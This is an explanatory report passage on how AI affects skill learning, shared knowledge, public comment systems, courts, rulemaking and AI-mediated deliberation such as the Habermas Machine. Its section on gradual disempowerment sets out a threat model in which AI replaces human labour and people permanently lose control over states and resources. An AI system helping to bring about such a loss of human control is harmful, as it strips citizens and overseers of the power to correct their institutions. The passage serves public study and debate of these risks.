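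Experiments with students and professionals suggest the same. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. Liu and colleagues note that a version designed to act as a tutor reduced the harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a smaller trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 software developers learned with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and had not finished the learning task significantly faster.

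Learners may not notice that they are learning less, because their work looks good while they have help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people's results with AI overstated how well they did alone afterwards. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But the researchers randomised only the cost of help, so weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for it.

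AI can also help people practise skills. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students rated the usefulness of a session about 1.3 points higher on a seven-point scale when they got AI feedback and reflected on particular things they had said. AI feedback with only a general reflection made no detectable difference. The trial was small and measured what students thought they had learned, not their skill. Test scores would be better evidence, because people who learn little from AI may still feel they have done well.

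The same distinction matters for political judgement. Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes an MIT Media Lab study that followed 67 people for four weeks. They were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that they became better at spotting fakes on their own. Maes, one of the researchers, told MIT News that people who delegate their thinking will not improve.

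Nobody has yet shown what ten years of AI use does to an experienced engineer or voter. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments measuring learning have had at most about a thousand participants, while datasets covering millions of interactions rarely record whether anyone learned. The randomised trials give good evidence that people learn less by copying answers from AI than by solving problems, but much weaker evidence that adults lose skills they already have.

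### From private answers to a smaller common stock

People who stop sharing what they learn make others worse off, whereas a student who copies answers mainly harms herself. Programmers used to post questions about errors on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where the solutions stayed online for anyone who later met the same error. A programmer who asks a chatbot may get equally good help, but nobody else can find the answer.

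Reliance on AI could lead to what Peterson called knowledge collapse, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). One cause is homogenisation, since similar models repeat the same points of view. Another is that as people get more answers in private, they add less to the public record. Without those additions, the record falls behind changes in software, diseases and laws. AI systems trained on it then give worse answers, even to people who still contribute.

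Answers could also deteriorate if AI systems learn from their own output. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports simulations in which a model's answers collapsed when the documents it retrieved were its own. Removing AI-written pages would not fully solve this. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then write the article herself. Software for detecting AI text would not flag the article, even though the list came from the model. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results cause a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

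### How a collapse would work

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how reliance on AI could erode shared knowledge. The model separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People acquire both through the same effort. A doctor who works through a hard case helps her patient and adds slightly to medical knowledge, but only the benefit to her patient motivates her. If an AI agent tells her what is wrong with the patient, she has less reason to make the effort and so adds less to medical knowledge.

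General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is a community's stock of it and n is what people's effort adds in one period, the stock in the next period, X′, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + n) + d

where d reflects how fast the world changes. To take invented numbers, let X be 5 and d be 0.1. Contributions of 5 per period keep the stock exactly where it is. If AI cuts contributions to 2 and they stay there, the stock shrinks for a while and then settles at about 3.6. The community knows less, but its knowledge doesn't collapse.

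Shared knowledge collapses only if people keep contributing less to it as the stock shrinks. In the model, they contribute less because their effort is worth less when there is less general knowledge. Studying a patient's symptoms, for example, does little good if nobody understands the disease. Whether knowledge collapses depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort.

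Once the stock is small, halving it cuts the reward for effort to about 71% of its previous level and the contributions needed to maintain the stock to a quarter. The stock recovers if effort stays above a quarter of its previous level, which happens when the elasticity of effort with respect to reward is below 4. With an elasticity of 2, for example, effort falls to a half, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking.

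Above 4, a community can sustain a large stock, but if the stock falls below a certain threshold, it dwindles to nothing. More accurate AI raises the threshold, and if the AI is accurate enough, no stock is large enough to survive. Below 4, better AI reduces the stock but doesn't make it collapse. In either case, very accurate AI makes people worse off in the long run, while moderately accurate AI can make them better off.

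These results rely on the strong assumption that advice about a particular case has no value without general knowledge. A patient who takes the right antibiotic will usually recover even if she has never heard of bacteria. The model's basic version also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some, the stock of general knowledge could still fall to a low level but no longer vanished.

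Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the outcome depends. An elasticity of 4 is high, since a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third. That might be realistic for volunteers who answer strangers' questions online, but doctors must complete years of training whatever tools they have. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model has no overlapping generations, so nobody in it grows old and teaches the young. The model shows how a collapse could happen, but it can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

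### What has happened to public sites

The best evidence of falling contributions comes from Stack Overflow. According to Kallel and El Louadi, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. An early version of that research, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated 15.6%. Its comparison sites included Stack Overflow's Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites, for which ChatGPT was a poorer substitute. A general loss of interest in online forums would probably have affected those sites too, so ChatGPT is a likely cause. Answers fell by 22%, from 543,533 to 425,391, in a simple before-and-after count in *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024).

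Many of the missing questions were basic. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before generative AI to about 6.7% three years later. If only basic questions had disappeared, the total would have fallen by about 29%. The total fell by about a quarter in the first six months, when the shift away from basic questions had only begun, and it kept falling, so some harder questions have probably disappeared too.

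Newer users account for most of the decline, while experienced contributors remain active, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). The remaining questions are more complex and better documented, so readers may even find the site more useful for now. But if it attracts few beginners, it may eventually run short of experts, since today's experts started as beginners.

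The pattern may not extend to other subjects. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no decline in posts asking for information and ruled out one of more than 3.4%. An earlier study reported an 8.3% decline in Reddit's advice communities. Programmers may have switched to chatbots especially quickly because they can test an answer by running the code.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Lyu and colleagues, who found that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Lost readers matter because some of them would have become editors. News sites have a similar problem, since an AI summary that answers a question removes the reason to click on its source. Lost clicks harm public knowledge indirectly if the publisher loses income and then reports less.

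### Does less activity mean less knowledge?

Some of the missing discussion may have moved to private chats and company wikis. Kallel and El Louadi warn that counting posts on one site can't show whether knowledge has moved or no longer exists. But even if a solution survives on a company's private wiki, programmers outside the company can't use it. AI companies that train on private chats could make some of this knowledge available again, but only through their own models.

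People may also use the time they save to produce something more valuable. If programmers stopped answering beginners' questions and wrote better public guides instead, shared knowledge could grow even as activity fell. Kallel and El Louadi accept that systematic evidence of such a shift would refute the model's central mechanism. AI can also add to shared knowledge directly, and has already helped scientists design new proteins.

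Alarm about new tools is old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. People probably memorise less than they did before books, but writing let them build up far more knowledge than anyone could remember. Searching the internet can also make people overrate how well they can explain things, as Marcoccia and colleagues note. But a search may turn up pages that disagree, which gives people a reason to pause, whereas a chatbot usually gives a single answer.

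Checking for oneself can also keep shared knowledge up to date. Rogers' paradox is the finding that copying others, though easier than learning from experience, may not leave a population better off in a changing world, because copiers add no new information. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which simulated people could also learn from an AI system that tracked the population's average. The paradox remained until they could relearn something for themselves after the AI's answer failed. Real people can do this only if they notice the failure and still have the skill to find a better answer. The film experiments give some reason to doubt that they will notice.

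### Deciding when few people know

When people who don't know the answer abstain from a group decision, they leave it to those who do. Suppose 100 residents vote on whether an embankment is safe. Twenty have inspected it, and each is independently right 90% of the time. The other 80 know nothing about it. If those 80 abstain, the majority will almost certainly be right. If they each toss a coin, the majority will still be right about 95% of the time, because their guesses mostly cancel out. But if all 80 follow the same AI system, which is right 80% of the time, they will always outvote the inspectors, and the town will be right only 80% of the time. As with the three engineers who started from one estimate, individuals become more accurate but the group becomes less accurate.

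If nobody has inspected the embankment, following the AI is much better than tossing a coin. A town therefore needs to find out who knows something before everyone consults the same system, for instance by asking residents to write down their own answers and reasons. Rewards for accuracy would probably help less than in the film experiments, because one vote rarely decides the outcome and a careless voter loses almost nothing.

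A decline in public knowledge does the most harm when a problem is new. An AI system may answer questions about past floods well for years after people stop publishing new measurements, so a town might not notice the missing data until the river starts to behave differently. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the Acemoglu model, describes a policy of temporarily halting AI agents and then permanently capping their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible, and it would give people worse advice in the meantime.

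They prefer improving the ways people pool checked knowledge, which raises welfare in the model without making anyone's AI less accurate. In a separate model, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*) find that AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, whereas replacing them with a single global system worsens it on at least one subject. Towns along a river, for example, could keep a shared public record of what they measured, what they built and whether it held, and train a system on that.

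## Can public institutions still hear citizens and answer to them?

A resident who finds a leak in an embankment still needs a public office to read her report, act on it and explain its decision. AI could make each step harder. It could bury her report under thousands of others and help officials make decisions for reasons nobody can check. Over time, it could also give people in power less need to keep her satisfied.

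### Effort as a filter and a signal

Writing to a public office takes time, which keeps the number of letters within what the staff can read and shows that the writer cares. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that many agencies must by law process everything they receive, so they depend on the time it takes to write to limit how much arrives.

An office that can read 500 submissions a week can keep up if it receives 400. If AI raises the number to 800, the backlog grows by 300 a week and reaches 15,600 after a year, when a new submission waits about 31 weeks to be read. If submissions then fall back to 400, the staff can reduce the backlog by only 100 a week and need three years to clear it.

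After the 2020 US election, activists sent local offices so many requests for public records that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. Sending that many requests without AI took a coordinated group, but one person with AI could now write as many.

Letters also become less informative when AI makes them easy to write. Imagine a rule that would cost 100 people $200 each and another 10,000 people $2 each. If writing a letter takes an evening that people value at $30, only the 100 write, and every letter the office receives is about a serious loss. If AI shortens the task to a length of time they value at $1, all 10,100 write, and the AI can make every letter sound equally distressed. Only about one letter in a hundred then comes from someone the rule would badly hurt.

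But effort was always an unfair filter. If 40 of the 100 struggle with written English, writing a letter might be more trouble for them than the $200 is worth, and the office would not have heard from them. With AI, it receives their letters, though it still has to find them among the others.

### Whose letters are these?

The fullest account of a dispute over mass comments comes from southern California. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, rejected proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters by 7 votes to 5. Most items on the board's agenda attract a handful of comments, but more than 20,000 opposed this proposal. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology, reports that the comments came through CiviClick,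 a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Agency insiders thought the comments almost certainly influenced the vote.

The evidence does not fully support that headline. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two had sent their letters, and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of letters sent without consent could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Board members also had other reasons to vote no. A federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, and the consultant behind the campaign counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. The case is weak evidence that AI swung a vote, but it shows that an agency can receive 20,000 letters without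 being able to find out whose opinions they express.

Officials elsewhere have had similar trouble. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, also sent through CiviClick, and learned that the named constituents had not written them. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) reports that ten San Francisco Bay Area residents disowned emails opposing clean-air rules, which were sent through another platform, Speak4. California lawmakers have asked the state's attorney general to investigate (CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026)). People can put false names on letters without AI, but using AI to vary the wording makes a campaign harder to spot.

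Official comment counts can also mislead for reasons unrelated to AI. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the US government's site for proposed rules, could claim it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change federal grant rules, when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site fixed the problem by removing one question from a form.

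Federal agencies have some protection against inflated comment counts. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how they make rules, requires them to consider the substance of comments but not the volume. Marcum and Paine, who have both worked through such comments as federal officials, explain this in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026). One new argument should therefore count for more than 100,000 copies of an old one, although the agency still has to find it. It also remains rare for a proposed rule to draw more than 100,000 comments. A board that includes elected politicians, like the one in California, has more reason to give weight to the number of comments.

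Making it easier for citizens to write doesn't always give them more influence. When an online petition site introduced AI, the petitions changed but their results did not, according to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025).

### Courts and ballots

Courts are more exposed than rule-making agencies, since a judge can't set aside a lawsuit just because it resembles a thousand others. In *Pro Se Automation*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied about 4.6 million federal civil cases in the United States, excluding those brought by prisoners. People who represent themselves (pro se litigants) had long filed about 11% of these cases. In the 2025 fiscal year they filed 16.8%. That was 41,490 cases, nearly double the average number before AI (The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*). The number of entries these cases added to court records in their first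 180 days rose by 158%. Since the number of cases had not quite doubled, the average case must also have generated more paperwork, and cases were not ending any sooner.

Both the timing and the text of the complaints suggest that AI is responsible. In a random sample of 1,600 complaints, Shah and Levy found that the share flagged as containing AI-written passages rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to more than 18% in 2026. But if filings nearly doubled, nearly half of them are additional, which is far more than 18%. Some litigants may rewrite the AI's draft or use AI only for advice, or something besides AI may have contributed to the increase. Shah and Levy's paper has not been peer reviewed (404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*), but *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%, which persisted after adjustment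 for earlier trends.

Many of these litigants are claiming rights that they might otherwise have let go. Self-represented employment suits rose by 49% in 2025 (Strom 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*). One litigant, a software manager who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, called AI a "game changer" (Law360, *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). But self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017 (ABA Journal, *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*), and *The New Pro Se* finds no clear sign that wider access has brought more success. The growth also has not been concentrated among the poorest groups, whom advocates of access to justice most want to help, and it may mean longer waits for everyone with a case before the same judge.

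AI could have a similar effect on ballot initiatives, which let citizens put a proposed law to a public vote if they collect enough signatures. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) expects AI to make initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting the law, finding likely supporters and tailoring the appeal to each one. He values initiatives as "safety valves" that release pressure when politicians ignore the public, but fears that a constant supply of them would leave no time for debate. His main example is a fictional European country that votes for mass deportation in 2029 after an AI-run campaign, which doesn't show how likely such an outcome is. Organisers still need signatures from real voters, and a legislature could require more of them, but a higher target would be harder for volunteers to meet than for a wealthy lobby.

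### Defences and their costs

Officials can use AI too. Federal agencies are already developing tools that sort public comments, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). If such a tool let the office in the earlier example read 900 submissions a week instead of 500, the backlog would never form. But the gain might not last, because every sender can get more attention by sending more, and the extra submissions would fill the new capacity.

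A tool that sorts public comments also affects which citizens are heard. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 genuine comments and 8,000 fabricated ones. A strict filter that removes 90% of the fabricated comments and 5% of the genuine ones would let through 800 fakes and block 100 genuine comments. A lenient filter that removes 60% of the fabricated comments and 1% of the genuine ones would block only 20 genuine comments but let through 3,200 fakes. Light editing is often enough to fool today's detectors, so an agency can't count on having a filter that catches most fakes and rarely blocks genuine comments. If the errors fall mainly on people who write in an unusual style, the tool will quietly exclude them.

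If an office limited each person to one submission, it wouldn't have to judge the text. The limit wouldn't have reduced the 10,100 letters in the earlier example, since each came from a different person. It would stop one actor from posing as thousands only if the office could tell people apart. That requires proof of personhood, the kind of credential that Schroeder and colleagues propose for social media accounts. Such proof could have settled much of the argument in California, where the air district is now considering a secure portal for comments. But, as on social media, it is hardest on people without identity documents and doesn't show who wrote the text. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that overwhelmed agencies will go further and introduce complicated forms or paid fast lanes, which suit organisations with staff and money.

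An agency could instead consult a panel of randomly selected citizens. Such a panel is hard to flood because nobody can volunteer for it, though organisers still have to check that the people they select are real. Ireland's citizens' assemblies work this way, and one of them led to the referendum that repealed the country's constitutional limits on abortion. But panels are expensive and small. A panel of 100 has only a 63% chance of including anyone from a group that makes up 1% of the population, so the people a rule would hurt most may be absent. Panel members are also unlikely to know that a certain heater won't fit in a certain kind of flat, which an open comment process can reveal. Agencies that use panels to weigh values will probably still need public comments to learn such facts.

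On 26 October 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, opened a study of how agencies receive and analyse public comments, with submissions due by 28 December (National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input*). The Conference's recommendations won't be binding, but agencies usually follow them.

### Reasons that nobody can check

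Officials who have heard from the public still owe it an explanation. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues, "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." Officials thought AI could do 80 to 90% of the work and produce a draft in 20 minutes (Ascher, 2026). Some staff were alarmed because the department's rules keep aircraft flying and prevent gas pipelines from exploding (Undark, 2026).

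Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency has to publish its proposal, take comments and justify the final rule in detail, and courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Writing the justification is part of the safeguard, because an official who can't explain a choice may have to reconsider it. But a language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any choice, including one that nobody thought through. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI (SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026)), and Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that agencies will find such decisions harder to defend. Courts do check agencies, but only after someone has read the rule, found the flaw and paid for a lawsuit. If a department publishes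 five times as many rules, the people outside government who scrutinise them will face a backlog.

Even a court may struggle to test a model's stated reasons, because it can't cross-examine the model and the law may keep the model's workings secret. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that an AI system can make millions of decisions, while appeals boards and auditors work at human speed.

AI can leave an appeals board with more errors to correct even if it gets a smaller share of its decisions wrong. If a welfare office decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 4% wrong, its appeals board has 400 errors to correct. An AI system that makes 200,000 decisions a year and gets only 1% wrong produces 2,000 errors. If the board can hear 500 cases a year, at least 1,500 wrong decisions stand. But if the system decides only the original 10,000 claims, errors fall to 100 and the board has fewer to correct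 than before. Much of the danger therefore comes from decisions that nobody made before, such as checking every recipient for fraud every month.

The Dutch government used automated systems to monitor welfare benefits with little human involvement, and more than 20,000 families were falsely accused of fraud. The scandal helped bring down the government in 2021. The systems were older than today's language models. The case supports both sides of the argument, because thousands of people could not get an error corrected when it mattered, but politicians eventually answered for it.

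Reliance on a few model providers also makes decisions harder to contest. Offices that use the same model share its mistakes, so a second office is less likely to catch the first one's errors. A government that has built its procedures around one company's product may also hesitate to investigate that company. Running an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to use and adapt, would reduce that dependence, but the government would still need scarce chips and skilled staff. Whichever model they use, officials can record the information behind each decision, the rule they applied and why it fitted the case, since people have little to base an appeal on without that record.

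### Why rulers have listened

A government that could read every letter and explain every decision would still need a reason to act on what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove much of that reason without any sudden takeover. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want much of the time, but nothing guarantees this.
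2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly just by being necessary, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The loss spreads from one system to another. A company that replaces its workers can spend the profits on lobbying against laws to protect workers.
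6. If enough systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose control of resources and events, perhaps even the ability to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues focus on how AI could replace the human labour that states rely on for taxes, security and law. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages gains by keeping them educated and productive. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. People also write, interpret and apply the law, and can use their discretion to soften it.

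Workers lose leverage over a government when it relies less on taxing their wages. Suppose a government collects 100 units a year in taxes, 80 of them from wages. A three-month general strike would cost it 20 units, and meeting the strikers' demands would cost 12, so it gives in. If taxes on AI companies later provide most of the revenue and wages only 20 units, the same strike costs 5, and the government does better to wait it out, even if the workers are just as angry and well organised as before.

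Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research showing that states that get most of their revenue from natural resources tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in the state's source of revenue. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think AI is more dangerous because it could weaken citizens' economic, political, military and ideological power at the same time. In the past, people who lost one kind of power could often use another to win it back.

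The historical evidence for the argument is fairly strong, since states often extended schooling and political rights when they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. The prediction is much less certain. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the loss of economic leverage they fear had not appeared in that figure when they wrote. They also have no measure of how far that share would have to fall before governments stopped listening to citizens.

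### What could keep governments answerable

Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, however little tax the voters pay. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians seek their support because they vote. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose political power as soon as they lost their jobs. These protections may be weaker over the longer run, because people have to enforce an election result. A president who loses and won't leave needs soldiers and officials to back him, and many would refuse, but automated forces might obey whoever controlled them. Even fairly elected politicians might have little control over what the state did if they relied on AI to draft and interpret their laws.

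The owners of AI also need public consent. They need permits for data centres, courts that protect their property and customers who trust them. Governments, too, can rule more easily when people comply willingly. As long as owners and governments depend on the public in these ways, citizens can demand something in return. The campaign in California makes sense only if board members care what residents think. But if a company can fake public support, its need for legitimacy protects residents much less. This objection is therefore strongest where officials can tell real consent from convincing fakes.

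AI could also make government more responsive by translating forms, explaining entitlements, summarising thousands of comments and helping offices clear their backlogs. This is the best answer to overload, provided that an office's capacity grows at least as fast as the flow of submissions. It does not address citizens' leverage over government, because a government can answer every letter within a day and still refuse what the letters ask for. Kulveit and colleagues expect that an AI-run state might deliver excellent services and low crime while its citizens steadily lost the ability to change its course.

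### Handing decisions over willingly

People might also give up influence without anyone taking it from them. In the Noema essay *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota argues that representative government has already trained them to do so. Citizens vote every few years and leave most other decisions to politicians and experts, a habit he calls a "paradigm of deference". AI fits easily into this arrangement. Officials with a backlog begin by consulting an algorithm, its recommendation becomes the default and then the rule, and eventually the clerks who could override it forget how to do so.

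Sorota doesn't think better explanations would solve the problem, since "a decision explained is still a decision imposed." People want the authorities to recognise them as equals whose views count, and they can't get that from a system unable to respect or disrespect anyone. He expects the resulting anger to feed populism and conspiracy theories.

He has little evidence that citizens will hand over political choices. He cites a Pew study in which people who saw an AI summary above their Google results opened far fewer links. That suggests people accept convenient answers about facts, not that they would let an AI system set their taxes. The Dutch families didn't choose automation either; officials chose it for them. David Altman even forecasts the opposite, that citizens will decide more questions themselves. Both forecasts could be right, though. A voter with four hours to study the ballot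 could spend an hour on each of four measures but only six minutes on each of forty, and with forty would be strongly tempted to ask a chatbot how to vote.

Delegation is often sensible, and Sorota agrees that surgeons should make surgical decisions. It becomes dangerous when people can't take back the power to decide. Voters can replace a mayor who followed bad AI advice on the city budget, but the new mayor will have to rely on the same advice unless someone at city hall can still draw up a budget without AI.

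## Can AI mediators help people find common ground?

A city that wants residents to help set its budget can hold a vote, open an online forum, or bring a hundred randomly chosen people together for several weekends. A vote includes everyone and counts them equally, but voters don't have to hear anyone else's reasons. Anyone can join a forum, but organised groups and people with free time tend to dominate it. The hundred can argue carefully and as equals, but no one else takes part. The political scientist James Fishkin calls this a trilemma because mass participation, political equality and real deliberation are hard to achieve together.

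Given enough time, a society can get closer to all three. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, experts and advocates argued through many rounds about how much waiting time, age and medical urgency should count. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the resulting ten-variable formula, but the process took 20 years. Tessler and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, ask whether AI could make such deliberation much faster.

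### How the Habermas Machine works

Their main example is the Habermas Machine, a system that DeepMind researchers built and named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. It works like a mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*, tested it mostly on groups of five, who followed these steps:

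1. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which statements to show the group. People then rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
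5. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The machine drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account. People rank these too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

A question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another.

The voting rule strongly affects what kind of statement wins. Suppose five people are discussing bus fares. Statement A would freeze fares, B would raise them slightly with a discount for poorer passengers, and C would raise them to pay for new routes.

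| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Three of the five people prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins even though only one person puts it first. A rule that eliminated the statement with the fewest first choices would drop B immediately, and A would then beat C by 3 to 2. If the majorities form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the Schulze method also uses the size of each majority.

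The Schulze method also keeps near-copies of a statement from hurting each other's chances. This helps when a language model writes the candidate statements, because it may produce three almost identical versions of a popular one. If people voted only for their favourite, those versions could split the vote and let a less popular statement win.

When the researchers removed different parts of the system, they found that the simulated election, which predicts people's rankings and combines them, did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed. The team built the machine by training Chinchilla, a fairly small and old DeepMind model, on rankings from earlier participants. It worked better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only written instructions.

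### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them recruited through a crowdsourcing site. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators to write group statements and paid them a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

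This advantage is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105 for the humans' statements, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues see speed and scale as the machine's main advantages. It wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

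Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split 4 to 1 scores 60 points and one split 3 to 2 scores 20. Groups scored about 8 points higher on average after using the machine. In a group of five, one person changing sides usually moves the score by 40 points, so the average increase is equivalent to a net shift of about one person in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

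In a separate experiment, 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and agreement did not change, so the machine's effect did not come only from exposing people to different views. But the researchers also found signs of similar convergence in discussions where people had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's. The benefit may come from reading a good statement of common ground, whoever wrote it. If so, the case for AI depends on its ability to write such statements for far more groups than human mediators could serve.

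A mediator trained to win approval might side with the majority. To test for this, the researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a scale between the two sides. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36. But people's own positions shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority, with the majority growing in about 30% of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26%.

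The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Agreement rose by a similar amount. Many groups also moved in the same direction on the same issue. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

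It is hard to know what caused these shifts. The researchers found no sign that groups moved towards whichever side the machine's statements favoured, which is some evidence against AI bias. But every group in the assembly used the machine, so the researchers couldn't compare them with people who discussed the same nine questions without it. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear, and the machine doesn't check facts. If all five members of a group believe the same false claim about prisons, it may include that claim in its statement of their common ground.

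The researchers measured opinions immediately before and after the discussions, so they couldn't tell whether the agreement lasted. In the persuasion experiments, most of the effect of a conversation with AI had faded months later. People might support a statement for longer if their group has argued over and approved it, but that needs to be tested separately.

### From five people to a city

The 2026 assessment by Tessler and colleagues explains how the machine might work for larger groups, though it reports no new experiment. A modern language model could read a thousand opinions at once. But a statement that a thousand people all accept may be too bland to be useful, and nobody could easily check whether the model had invented some of the opinions behind it.

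They suggest building agreement in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine the statements from ten tables at a time and merge the ten results. A sceptical resident could follow her own table's statement upwards and check each merger, which would involve only ten texts. But layers could filter out minority views. If one resident in ten uses a wheelchair, each table will have about one wheelchair user. If most tables leave that person's point out, it may never reach the final statement.

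Layers would not solve the problem of people who misrepresent their views. In the bus-fare example, suppose the two people who prefer A falsely rank B last. B then loses to C by 4 to 1, and under the Schulze method A and C tie for first place. The pair might now get A, but they might also get C, which they like least. Participants in the experiments had little reason to try this, because no actual bus fare or prison sentence depended on the result. In a real dispute, a well-organised lobby could learn which opinions shift the machine's statements in its favour and tell its members what to write.

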